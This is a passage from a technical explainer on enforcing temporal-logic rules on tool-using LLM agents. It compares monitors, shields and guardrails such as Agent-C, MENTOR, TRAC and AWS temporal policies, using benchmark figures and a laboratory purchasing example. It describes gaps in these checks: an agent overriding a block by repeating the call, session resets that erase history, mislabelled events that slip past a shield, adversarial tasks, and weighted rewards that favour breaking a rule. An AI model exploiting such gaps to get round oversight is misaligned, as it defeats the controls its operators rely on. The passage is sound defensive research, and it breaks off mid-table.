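- *Block-and-warn*: the program blocks a call that would break a constraint and warns the model. If the model's next call is exactly the same, the program lets it through as a deliberate override.
- *Soft-block*: the program blocks the call without allowing an override, and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

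Both blocking settings act only on constraints with bad prefixes. The program checks duties such as "eventually call this tool" when the run ends.

| Model | C, baseline | C, block-and-warn | C, soft-block | Correct answers, baseline | Correct, block-and-warn | Correct, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
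| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised the average share of correct answers by about 2 percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than at baseline, as did all seven models under soft-block.

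Checking a model's answers cannot replace checking the order of its calls. In the baseline runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94.4% of the time but satisfied only 15.3% of the constraints on the overall order of calls. Every model did worst on this kind of constraint.

Under block-and-warn, the program blocked 62,811 calls for breaking the overall order, and models overrode the block by repeating the call in only 680 cases, about 1%. This design is sensible for a procedure with some flexibility, but under R1 each of those 680 calls could have been a forbidden order.

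For training, *AgentLTL* combines three terms:

R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × similarity to the correct trace

Correctness is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Similarity is e^(−d), where d is the number of edits needed to turn one trace into the other. The two researchers used this reward to finetune Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates.

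On two patterns left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model also improved on tools with unfamiliar names, so it had learned more than which names to call. But compliance fell on 3 of the 17 templates in the validation tests. The largest drop, from 0.956 to 0.560, was on a template with nested loops. These results come from a single small model, and even with compliance at 0.775, the average run violated constraints carrying more than a fifth of the total weight.

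### A weighted score and an absolute rule

A weighted score attaches a finite penalty to breaking each rule, just as K does. In one of *AgentLTL*'s example tasks, the weights add up to 46.5. If R1 were one of those constraints, with a weight of 4, breaking it would lower the compliance score by 4/46.5, or about 0.086, and the training reward by half of that, 0.043. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 0.225. Even if the forbidden order also reduced the similarity term by 0.158, as one extra call does in an otherwise perfect trace, the agent would earn a higher reward by breaking R1 to get the answer right.

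The laboratory could give R1 more weight. If the other constraints keep their total weight of 42.5, R1 needs a weight of about 35 before the loss of compliance alone outweighs a right answer. The other constraints together would then make up little more than half of the score.

An agent can also have a high average score while often breaking one rule. The best score in the benchmark was 0.961, by Gemma-4-31B under block-and-warn. With R1 weighted 4 in that example task, an agent could reach the same average by breaking R1 in 45% of its runs and following every other rule.

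The laboratory could also set the whole reward to 0 whenever the agent breaks R1. This comes closer to a prohibition, but it removes the partial credit that *AgentLTL*'s weights provide. The training method makes 16 attempts at each task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all 16 break R1, they all get 0, and the model learns nothing from that task. To keep partial credit for ordinary rules, the laboratory can leave R1 out of the average, count violations of it separately and block forbidden orders with no override.

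## Blocking forbidden actions at run time

To block a forbidden order, the laboratory needs an *enforcer*, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and can stop it. An enforcer reads the same event labels as a monitor, but it acts on its verdict instead of only reporting it. The rules it can enforce depend on what it can do to a run and which events it can prevent.

### Halting the run

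Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied an enforcer that watches a program step by step and ends the run if the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. In the paper's first example, which has the same form as R1, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for before the read and one for after. The second state has no transition for sending, so the enforcer stops the program if it tries to send a message there.

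Schneider proved that such an enforcer can enforce only safety properties. Let P be the set of traces that comply with the rule, this time including finite ones, because a run may end at any step. The argument has three parts:

1. The enforcer sees only one run, so the rule must judge each trace by itself. This excludes rules about information flow, such as "nobody can infer the budget from the orders", because they compare several possible runs.
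2. The enforcer cannot see the future. If a finite trace u breaks the rule, the enforcer must prevent u, because the run may end there. This cuts off every continuation of u as well, so none of them may be compliant: if u ∉ P, then uσ ∉ P for every σ.
3. The enforcer has to act after finitely many steps: if σ ∉ P, then σ[1..i] ∉ P for some i.

Every violating trace has a finite beginning that breaks the rule (third part), and no continuation of that beginning complies (second part). That beginning is therefore a bad prefix, so P is a safety property.

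The strong approval rule, ¬order U approve, fails the second condition. The run "report" violates the rule because no approval has come, but "report, approve" complies. If the enforcer permits the report, the run may end in violation, but blocking the report prevents a compliant run.

The converse of Schneider's result is false, since some safety properties are not enforceable. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. An enforcer cannot guarantee this, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting the program also stops the count, so the rule is enforceable.

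Refusing a forbidden order and letting the agent continue is usually better than halting the run. If the agent has a delivery on the shelf when it attempts the order, halting enforces R1 but leaves nobody to dispose of the delivery. Schneider also considered refusal, and noted that adding it does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines what an enforcer gains when it can also suppress the program's actions or insert its own. The paper calls this model an edit automaton, a term from the earlier paper *Edit Automata*. It requires an enforcer to be *sound*, meaning that every trace it outputs complies with the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves compliant traces unchanged. An enforcer that refuses every action is sound for R1 but not transparent.

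For R2, which forbids ordering before approval, the extra powers mainly make enforcement less disruptive. If the agent orders too early, the enforcer can hold the order back and send it once the approval arrives, which satisfies R2 without making the agent start again.

The extra powers also make some liveness properties enforceable. Ligatti and colleagues define *infinite renewal* properties, for which an endless trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. R3, the duty to dispose of deliveries, is an infinite renewal property because its automaton accepts an endless trace exactly when it visits *empty* infinitely often. "Only finitely many attempts" does not meet the definition, because a trace that alternates forever between attempts and pauses violates it even though infinitely many of the trace's finite beginnings comply.

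To enforce an infinite renewal property, the enforcer withholds actions until they complete a compliant trace, and releases them together. This works well inside software. Suppose the agent must eventually close every entry it opens in an inventory database. The enforcer can keep the agent's changes in memory and write them to the database only when the agent closes the entry, so the database never contains an abandoned entry. This rule has the same form as R3, but the method makes no sense for R3, because the enforcer would have to withhold a delivery until the agent had disposed of it.

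Insertion also has limits. An enforcer could reasonably send a report that the agent forgot. But if it inserted an approval before every order placed too early, the trace would satisfy R2 even though nobody had approved those orders.

### Events that an enforcer can only observe

Ligatti and colleagues assume that every action passes through the enforcer, but deliveries, flags and the passing of time do not. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes *controllable* events, which the enforcer can prevent, from *only-observable* events. In the laboratory, the enforcer can prevent the agent's own actions but can only observe other events.

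They return to enforcers that halt the run, and they adapt the definition of safety so that every violating trace must have a bad prefix that does not end in an only-observable event. This means the violation must become certain at a step the enforcer could have refused.

One of their examples is a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failed login. The enforcer cannot prevent the failed login or the clock ticks, but it can refuse a login during that period, so the rule is enforceable. Another rule requires a response within three time units of a request. It is not enforceable, because a clock tick that the enforcer cannot prevent completes the violation, as with a deadline for disposal.

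A laboratory that flags a project may really want no more material to arrive. The literal rule is

G(flag → G ¬receive)

This is a safety property, but the enforcer cannot block the delivery that completes a violation. The rule has to ban orders instead, as R1 does. However, the trace "approve, order, flag, receive" satisfies R1 but breaks the ban on deliveries, because the material was already in transit when the flag came. An enforcer could guarantee the ban on deliveries only by refusing every order from the start, since a flag might come while any order was in transit. Cancelling open orders after a flag would help, but the supplier may already have shipped them.

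Basin and colleagues also studied whether a program can decide in advance if a rule is enforceable. A program can decide this for rules that finite automata can express, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. For rules that need a pushdown machine, such as some that compare unlimited counts, no program can decide this in every case. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces the two kinds of event with a lattice, a partial ordering of levels of control.

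### Shielding as a game

A shield must account for what may happen after it permits an action. The standard method treats the run as a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the environment determines what else happens, such as a flag or a delivery. The agent wins if the trace complies with the rules.

Before the run, a program computes the set W of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. For a safety property, it starts with every state except *violated* and repeatedly removes states:

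W₀ = all states except *violated*

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ where the agent has some action after which every response leads to a state in Wₖ

There are finitely many states, so the program eventually stops removing them, and the remaining states form W. During the run, the shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a state in W.

If R1's ban starts one step after the flag, W contains both *clean* and *flagged*, because the agent can always choose not to order. The shield then blocks only orders in *flagged*. If the ban also covers the step in which the flag appears, the shield blocks every order from the start, because a new flag might appear in the same step as any order.

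### When two rules trap the agent

Suppose the laboratory needs a waste contractor to dispose of its material, and the agent hires contractors through the purchasing system, so hiring one counts as an order. After the trace "approve, order, receive, flag", R3 requires disposal, which requires a contractor, but R1 forbids hiring one. The agent has broken neither rule, but it can no longer satisfy both.

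A shield that checks only R1 permits every step on the way to this dead end. A shield that solves the game for both rules can avoid it. Assume that purchasing is approved, that the agent handles one delivery at a time, and that a contractor hired in advance will come when needed. The table shows what a flag would do after each action:

| Action | Situation if a flag arrives before the agent's next action |
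|---|---|
| Order material with no contractor hired | The agent will receive material and cannot hire anyone to collect it |
| Hire a contractor first | The agent has no material and can comply by ordering none |
| Order material after hiring a contractor | The contractor can still collect the material |

The first remedy is to look ahead. The shield blocks the order for material until the agent has hired a contractor, even though nobody has flagged the project and the order itself breaks no rule. The laboratory may therefore pay for a contractor it never needs. The shield requires one even if flags are extremely rare, because the game models only whether a flag can arrive, not how likely it is. If contractors refuse bookings until the waste exists, no order for material is safe, so the shield blocks them all.

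The second remedy is to narrow the event "order". The laboratory can replace it with two labels, "order_material" and "order_disposal", and change R1 to

G(flag → G ¬order_material)

The agent can now hire a contractor after a flag. But the labelling function has to distinguish the two kinds of purchase, and any purchase it mislabels as disposal is not blocked. Narrowing the ban is still the better remedy here, because the laboratory presumably never meant to forbid waste collection. Looking ahead is more useful when both rules are written as intended.

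An enforcer can also pass a difficult case to a person. SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), does this for robots controlled by language models. Before the robot acts, SafeGate authorises or rejects each command, or defers it if critical information is missing. For each authorised command, it compiles conditions that must always be true, conditions that must be true before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot.

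### Contracts between the agent and its environment

In the contractor example, the agent cannot fulfil its duty if the reviewer raises a flag at the wrong moment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) makes such dependencies explicit. Each contract has an *assumption* A about the environment and a *guarantee* G that the agent must provide. The agent meets the contract if every trace it can produce satisfies G or violates A. Both parts are LTLf formulas, which the paper's system, ContrAgent, compiles into finite automata.

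For R3, the assumption could be "no flag arrives while a delivery is waiting". If one does, the assumption fails and the agent has not broken the contract. This settles who is responsible, but the material is still on the shelf, so the laboratory also needs a plan for that case.

ContrAgent blocks an action only if it would make a violation permanent. After a delivery, R3's contract stays active while the disposal is pending, and it fails only if the session ends before the disposal. Xiao and colleagues proved that checking during the run and checking the finished trace find the same failures if the assumption is true of the complete trace and the guarantee is a safety property. With R3, the two checks can give different results, because the live check may find no action to block while the final check still finds an undisposed delivery.

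### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues presented Agent-C, an enforcer for tool-using language models, in December 2025. Developers write rules in a small language with predicates such as *Before*, *After* and *Seq*. R2 is a *Before* rule, because every order needs an earlier approval, and R3 is an *After* rule. *Seq* states that one call follows another at some point in the trace, so R1 is its negation:

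¬Seq(flag, order)

This works only if the flag appears in the trace as a tool call or as part of a call's output.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A solver then checks whether any finite continuation of the trace complies with the rules. If one exists, Agent-C runs the call. Otherwise it discards the call and generates another. With open-weight models, it can go back to the start of the function name and choose different tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. This requires token probabilities, which commercial providers do not expose, so Agent-C prompts their models again from the beginning. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the model receives before its next attempt.

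The solver checks whether a compliant continuation exists, which is weaker than the game's requirement that the agent can guarantee one. In the contractor example, the solver allows the first order for material because the project might never receive a flag. If the rules also require a contractor for disposal, no compliant continuation exists once the flag arrives. The solver then rejects every further call, including a harmless report, and the run can end only in an error state.

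Agent-C also uses this error state when a model tries to finish before fulfilling a duty. Kamath and colleagues proved that every run that ends normally complies with the specification, but their theorem does not cover runs that end in an error.

They tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary customer-service tasks and 34 adversarial ones, in which the user tries to get the agent to break the shop's or airline's policy. *Conformance* is the share of runs that follow the policy, and *utility* is the share that follow it and also complete the task. Across the tests, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%. The separate results are:

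| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With Agent-C | GPT-5 | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, conformance | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Retail, utility | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, conformance | 70.0% | 100% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Airline, utility | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial retail, conformance | 23.5% | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Adversarial airline, conformance | 47.1% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |

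The adversarial tasks lower the unprotected models' overall figures. On the ordinary tasks alone, both models already followed the policy in about 86% of runs. The utility gains are modest, and the 1.5-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks is about as large as the reported uncertainty.

Smaller models gained much more. Qwen3-32B's utility on retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. But Agent-C did not always beat the other guardrails on utility. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 35.8% with Agent-C and 38.7% with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules. Checking also takes time. The average ordinary task took Qwen3-32B 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

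### What a score of 100% means

If the same specification blocks the calls and defines compliance, the soundness theorem predicts a score of 100%. A lower score would reveal a bug in the program. A perfect score shows that the program enforces the formulas, but not that the formulas capture the written policy.

Suppose the laboratory writes R1 for "order" but forgets to include renewals of standing orders in that label. The agent could then renew an order after a flag, and the run would still pass both the enforcer and the scorer. The guarantee also requires accurate information about the outside world. Agent-C looks up facts such as who owns an order, on the assumption that no other process changes them in the meantime.

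With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in every airline run but completed only 43.5% of the tasks. Task completion matters alongside compliance because an agent that refuses every task would also follow the policy in every run.

The harm measure is less circular. For each adversarial task, the researchers listed by hand the sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out such a sequence in 29.4% of retail runs and 11.8% of airline runs without Agent-C, and in no runs with Agent-C. This is good evidence that the rules stopped the attacks tested, but there were only 34. If those attacks were independent samples of a wider set, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 8%.

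### MENTOR: from a written manual to a shield

*MENTOR* (October 2026) starts from a manual written for people. One language model translates the manual into LTL formulas and constraints on arguments. A second model writes example traces and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the formulas' results on the same traces and sends disagreements back to the models. A third model settles those they cannot resolve. Agreement is evidence that the formulas match the manual, but not proof, because the models can misread the manual in the same way.

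Another program turns the LTL formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. For each state of the game, it marks calls as *unsafe* if they break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and as *progressing* if they help fulfil an open duty. The shield blocks unsafe calls and recommends progressing ones. For example, if the laboratory's agent tried to order before approval, the shield could block the order and recommend requesting approval first.

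*MENTOR* also blocks the call "done" while a duty is open, as in the end-of-task check for undisposed deliveries. On the main benchmark, the shield stops blocking "done" after 25 tool calls, and the run ends after 40 in any case. An agent that reaches either limit can therefore finish with a duty unfulfilled.

The recommendations matter because a model that is blocked without being given an alternative often tries the same thing again. In one airline task, the guardrail model DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated them all as needing the user's confirmation. In another task, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and 5 runs ended without any booking. Blocking also lowered the share of correct answers for all seven models in AgentLTL's soft-block setting.

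Some models also fail to follow advice. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B kept repeating a blocked call even after receiving the shield's advice on what to do first. When a model's token probabilities are accessible, *MENTOR* can set to zero the probability of tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and raise the probability of tokens that begin calls that make progress. With this change, Llama completed the task.

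The main measure is Pass^5, the probability that five runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. It is a strict measure: an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has a Pass^5 of only 59%. On the four domains of the benchmark MANTRA, the results for two commercial models were:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | With *MENTOR* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With *MENTOR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
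| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (treating patients in a game) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

*MENTOR* compares its guardrail with others on open-weight models. In the operations domain, Gemma 4 scored 51% with no guardrail, 28% with DynaGuard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with *MENTOR*'s text advice. Progent checks each call against rules that a language model may revise during the run. In a separate comparison on held-out operations tasks, Qwen3.6 scored 77% with AgentSpec and 70% with *MENTOR*. The standard errors are about 7 percentage points, so neither gap between AgentSpec and *MENTOR* is conclusive.

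These scores are lower than Agent-C's 100%, but they come from a harder test. The benchmark's evaluator decides whether a run succeeded, so a mistranslated rule, a wrong label or an unfinished task can lower the score. The evaluator is not fully independent, because the same four researchers built MANTRA.

An outside evaluator can be wrong too. In a patient-intake task from another benchmark, SOP-Bench, agents had to look up a patient's details and use the results to register the patient. The scorer ignored the arguments of the agents' calls. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the scorer counted as successful, the agent had registered the patient with details that did not match the lookups.

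### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers rules of this kind as a commercial product. AWS's *Temporal policies* (2026) describes rules that check an agent's tool calls against its earlier calls in the same session. Developers write them in Dogwood, an open-source language with four main temporal operators:

- *formerly within*: a matching event occurred within a given time
- *since within*: a condition has been true since an earlier event within a given time
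- *count*: the number of matching events
- *sum*: the total of a value, such as an amount of money, over matching events

Each rule either permits or forbids an action. The system allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. One engine can hold up to 25 temporal policies, each with at most three temporal operators, and no condition can cover events from more than 24 hours ago.

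AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives worked examples for a bank agent. One permits a transfer only if the agent has looked up the destination account in the past hour. Another makes each approval valid for a single transfer by requiring that no transfer has gone through since the latest approval. The second policy is stricter than R2, where one approval covers every later order.

The 24-hour limit makes R2 stricter and R1 looser. R2 becomes "permit an order if an approval came within the past 24 hours", so the agent has to obtain a new approval when the old one expires. R1 becomes "forbid an order if a flag came within the past 24 hours", so a flag stops counting after a day, and the agent can then order again if a "permit" rule applies.

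The same asymmetry appears when a session ends, because each session has its own history. In a new session, R2 requires a new approval, but R1 has no record of the flag. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller, because the caller chooses the session ID and can reset the count by starting a new session. If a developer adds or updates a temporal policy, the system ends all sessions that use temporal policies, and new sessions start with an empty history.

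The laboratory can avoid the forgotten flag by rewriting R1 as a "permit" rule that allows an order only if a review within the past 24 hours found no concerns and no flag has come since. If the history is missing, the system refuses the order. The engine must receive the reviews and flags as results of recorded tool calls. This version is less strict than R1 because a new review can allow orders again after a flag. For a permanent ban, the laboratory needs a record outside the session, such as the "flagged" field in the project's file.

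## Recognising A and B in what an agent does

A permanent record of flags is useful only if the labelling function recognises a flag when it arrives. A reviewer may write "please hold off on this one for now" in the middle of a long message, and the function has to classify that as a flag or not. So far we have assumed that it always does this correctly.

Alamdari and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their monitor, Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC). At each step, TRAC sends the history to a labelling function and then uses progression to work out what the rule still requires. Their soundness theorem guarantees that every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict is correct for any LTL formula, but only if the labelling function never assigns a wrong label or omits a relevant one.

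### What one wrong label does

Suppose the labelling function recognises 95% of flags. In the other 5% of flagged projects, R1's machine stays in *clean*. A shield that relies on it then permits every order, even though the formula is exact and the program has no bugs. Nobody gets a warning, because the monitor reports "undecided", as it does for a project that never had a flag.

If the function also recognises 95% of orders, and the errors are independent, it catches a given forbidden order only 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the time. Missing the flag is worse than missing an order, because it lets every forbidden order through instead of just one. A second message about the same concern would cut the miss rate for flags from 5% to 0.25% if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since a function that misses a phrase once is likely to miss it again.

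A false alarm also has a lasting effect, because R1 never lifts the ban. If the function wrongly reports a flag at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false flag in a run of 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%. At 0.1% of steps, the chance is still about 18%.

Which mistakes are dangerous depends on what the label does in the rule:

| Label | If the function misses it | If the function reports it falsely |
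|---|---|---|
| flag (R1) | all later orders go out | R1 bans legitimate orders for good |
| order (R1, R2) | a forbidden order goes out | the shield may block a harmless action |
| approve (R2) | the shield blocks legitimate orders | orders go out without approval |
| receive (R3) | nobody tracks the delivery | the agent has a duty to dispose of nothing |
| dispose (R3) | the duty stays open | material stays on the shelf |

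A single accuracy figure hides these differences. If one step in 100 contains a flag, a function that never reports a flag is 99% accurate. The laboratory needs separate miss and false-alarm rates for each label. For flags, it can avoid most of the problem by having reviewers press a button in the purchasing system, because ordinary code can read a button press without interpreting prose.

### Language models as judges and as labellers

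Instead of using labels and formulas, a laboratory could give a language model the whole log and the rules in English, and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC in three simulated environments:

- *IPC-Trucks* is a delivery-planning problem with 20 packages and rules such as "package 3 should be delivered before package 2".
- *TextWorld* is a text-based cooking game. One rule requires the agent to examine each item in the step after taking it.
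- *ScienceWorld* simulates elementary science experiments. One rule requires the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

Several language models, acting as agents, produced the logs. Some judges received only the log and the rules, some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some received the examples plus the true labels for every step. TRAC used a language model only to label the steps. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs with the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it reports.

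TRAC scored highest throughout. Alamdari and colleagues found that even small labelling models with TRAC beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the true labels did not reliably help, so the judges' main difficulty was reasoning about order and timing.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so it could lose points only through labelling errors. The test also left out formula errors, because the researchers wrote the formulas by hand for two environments and compiled them from a formal planning language for the third.

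The labelling accuracies were:

| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

On IPC-Trucks, all six models mislabelled more than a fifth of cases, and a larger model was no better than a small one. One possible reason is that some of these labels, such as whether a storage area is free, depend on earlier actions. These six models and GPT-4o mini, which the experiments also used, date from 2024 or 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results do not show how well current ones label or judge.

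To isolate the judges' difficulty with time, the researchers generated artificial logs in which each step listed a random animal, shape, colour and number. Recognising the events was trivial, and guessing would score 50%. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), "A happens, and B happens at some later step". The complex rule was a tree of 16 alternative sequences. The tests varied three things:

- *The distance between events*, from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and fell almost to guessing.
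- *The number of rules to check at once*, from 1 to 20.
- *The number of propositions per step*, which grew as each step described more animals and shapes.

In all three tests, smaller models lost accuracy on the simple rule. The strongest models handled it well but lost accuracy in the same way on the complex rule. Stating the rule in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help. The judges had no tools, and a judge that could write and run a short program might avoid these errors. Distance does not affect R1's machine, because it can stay in *flagged* for any number of steps.

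A poor labeller can also make an agent do worse with a shield than without one. *MENTOR* uses a language model to label task descriptions and free-text results. In the game about treating patients, an agent based on Qwen3 had an 80% chance of succeeding in three runs out of three when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. With five open-weight labellers that had no special training, the chance was between 2% and 7%. Without a shield, the same agent had a 33% chance of succeeding in five runs out of five, which is a harder test. Training a small open-weight model on GPT-4.1's labels raised the three-run figure to 68%. In the retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference.

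### Starting again after an error

One variant of TRAC resets the rule to its original form after every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. This lets it count repeated violations and prevents a single labelling error from determining the verdict permanently.

The reset would not work with the laboratory's labels. After "flag, order", TRAC reports a violation and resets R1, which erases the flag, so a second order goes unreported. Under R2, an approval satisfies the rule and triggers a reset, so TRAC reports the legitimate order that follows as a violation. Labels for lasting conditions, such as "the project has an open flag" and "purchasing has approval", solve both problems because they are still true after the reset.

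### Predicting a violation

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's model, looks three steps ahead and checks each continuation against the rules. If the share that breaks a rule reaches a set threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
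- It adds what the rule still requires to the agent's prompt, in English.
- It replaces the output with one from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times per environment. The trucks problem had only five packages, and the ScienceWorld task was mixing paint. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The researchers chose capable models that still broke rules fairly often, so the strongest models may have less to gain.

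Unlike a shield, these methods do not guarantee compliance, because the replacement output can also break the rule. Sampling can also miss rare violations. If the agent would place a forbidden order in 10% of continuations, five samples contain no such order 59% of the time. The sampled continuations include no new messages, so the monitor cannot predict a flag.

### How broad an event should be

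A labelling function can follow its definitions correctly and still fail because the definitions are wrong. If "order" means any purchase, R1 stops a flagged project from buying printer paper or paying for a repair. If "order" means one specific tool call, the agent can get the same material another way, such as by asking a colleague to buy it.

The laboratory could define the event by its effect, as "anything that commits the laboratory to receiving material". This covers every route, but a language model or a person then has to judge whether the event has happened, because the tool's name no longer settles it. That brings back labelling errors. A safer default is to list the calls that certainly buy nothing and treat every other call as an order until somebody has reviewed it. A newly added tool is then unavailable after a flag, which is inconvenient, but the agent can't use it to get around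 the rule.

It is safer to define a label broadly if it triggers or breaks a prohibition, as "flag" and "order" do, and narrowly if it lifts a prohibition or fulfils a duty, as "clear", "approve" and "dispose" do. "Dispose" can also break a prohibition, because the hold rule forbids disposal after a flag, while R3 requires it. If the definition includes moving material to a waste shelf, the hold rule becomes stricter, but an agent can more easily satisfy R3 without getting rid of anything. The laboratory therefore needs a broad label for the hold rule and a separate one for R3 that is true only when the waste contractor confirms collection.

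*MENTOR* distinguishes between labels that a program can evaluate using only the proposed call and labels that also depend on the call's result. A shield acts before the call runs, so it can use only the first kind to block an action. R1 should therefore forbid attempts to order, whether or not they would succeed. Approval and disposal should count only when the result confirms them.

### Attaching the label to the right item

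If the laboratory writes a separate rule for each item, the labelling function must also identify which item an event concerns. If it identifies the wrong item, the shield leaves the flagged item available and bans one that nobody flagged.

*MENTOR* extracts an identifier from each call's arguments or result, and ignores capitalisation and surrounding spaces when it compares identifiers. "ITEM-12" therefore matches "item-12" but not "item 12", so a flag on "item 12" would not stop an order for "ITEM-12". Catalogue numbers reduce this risk, but two suppliers may use different numbers for the same product, so somebody has to maintain a table that links them.

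One order may also contain several items, and the shield has to check each one. If the program finds no identifier, *MENTOR* assigns the event to no item, so none of the rules for individual items apply to it. For a ban, the laboratory should instead treat an order for an unrecognised item as if it contained every flagged item.

### Labels as degrees of belief

A classifier usually outputs a number, such as a 0.6 probability that a message is a flag. Converting that number to "true" or "false" discards the uncertainty. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) keep the probabilities and use them to calculate how likely the machine is to be in each state. After that message, R1's machine would be in *flagged* with probability 0.6, and the laboratory could refer the next order to a person.

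Small probabilities accumulate, though. If the classifier gives each of 200 messages a 1% chance of being a flag, the machine has an 87% probability of ending in *flagged*. This is correct if each message independently has that chance, but far too high if the classifier never outputs less than 1%.

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is none. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, separate these cases by replacing each label with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations for a statement and s against it, a common choice is

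b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, u is 1. With 50 observations for and 50 against, b and d are both about 0.49 and u is about 0.02. The laboratory might look for more information in the first case and ask the reviewer to decide in the second. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds at which the monitor reports a verdict.

The logic pools evidence across steps, which works well for lasting conditions such as "the project has an open flag" but badly for single events. If 99 steps contain no order and one does, simple pooling gives a disbelief in "no order" of only 1/102, or about 1%, even though a forbidden order occurred. The logic also omits "until", so it cannot express R2.

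Labelling thousands of steps by hand to train a classifier takes a lot of work. Umili and colleagues instead learn the labels from the known rule and the rewards the agent receives. This risks a *reasoning shortcut*, a set of wrong labels that still gives the right results. Suppose an order requires approval from both a manager and a safety officer. A labelling function that swaps the two gives the right verdict on every trace, so no amount of this data can expose the mistake. It leads to wrong verdicts when the laboratory reuses the labels in a rule that mentions only the safety officer. The paper includes an algorithm that finds such shortcuts in a rule before training.

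### When people write the wrong formula

TRAC's theorem is about the formula it receives, which may not express the rule that its author had in mind. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL before:

| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
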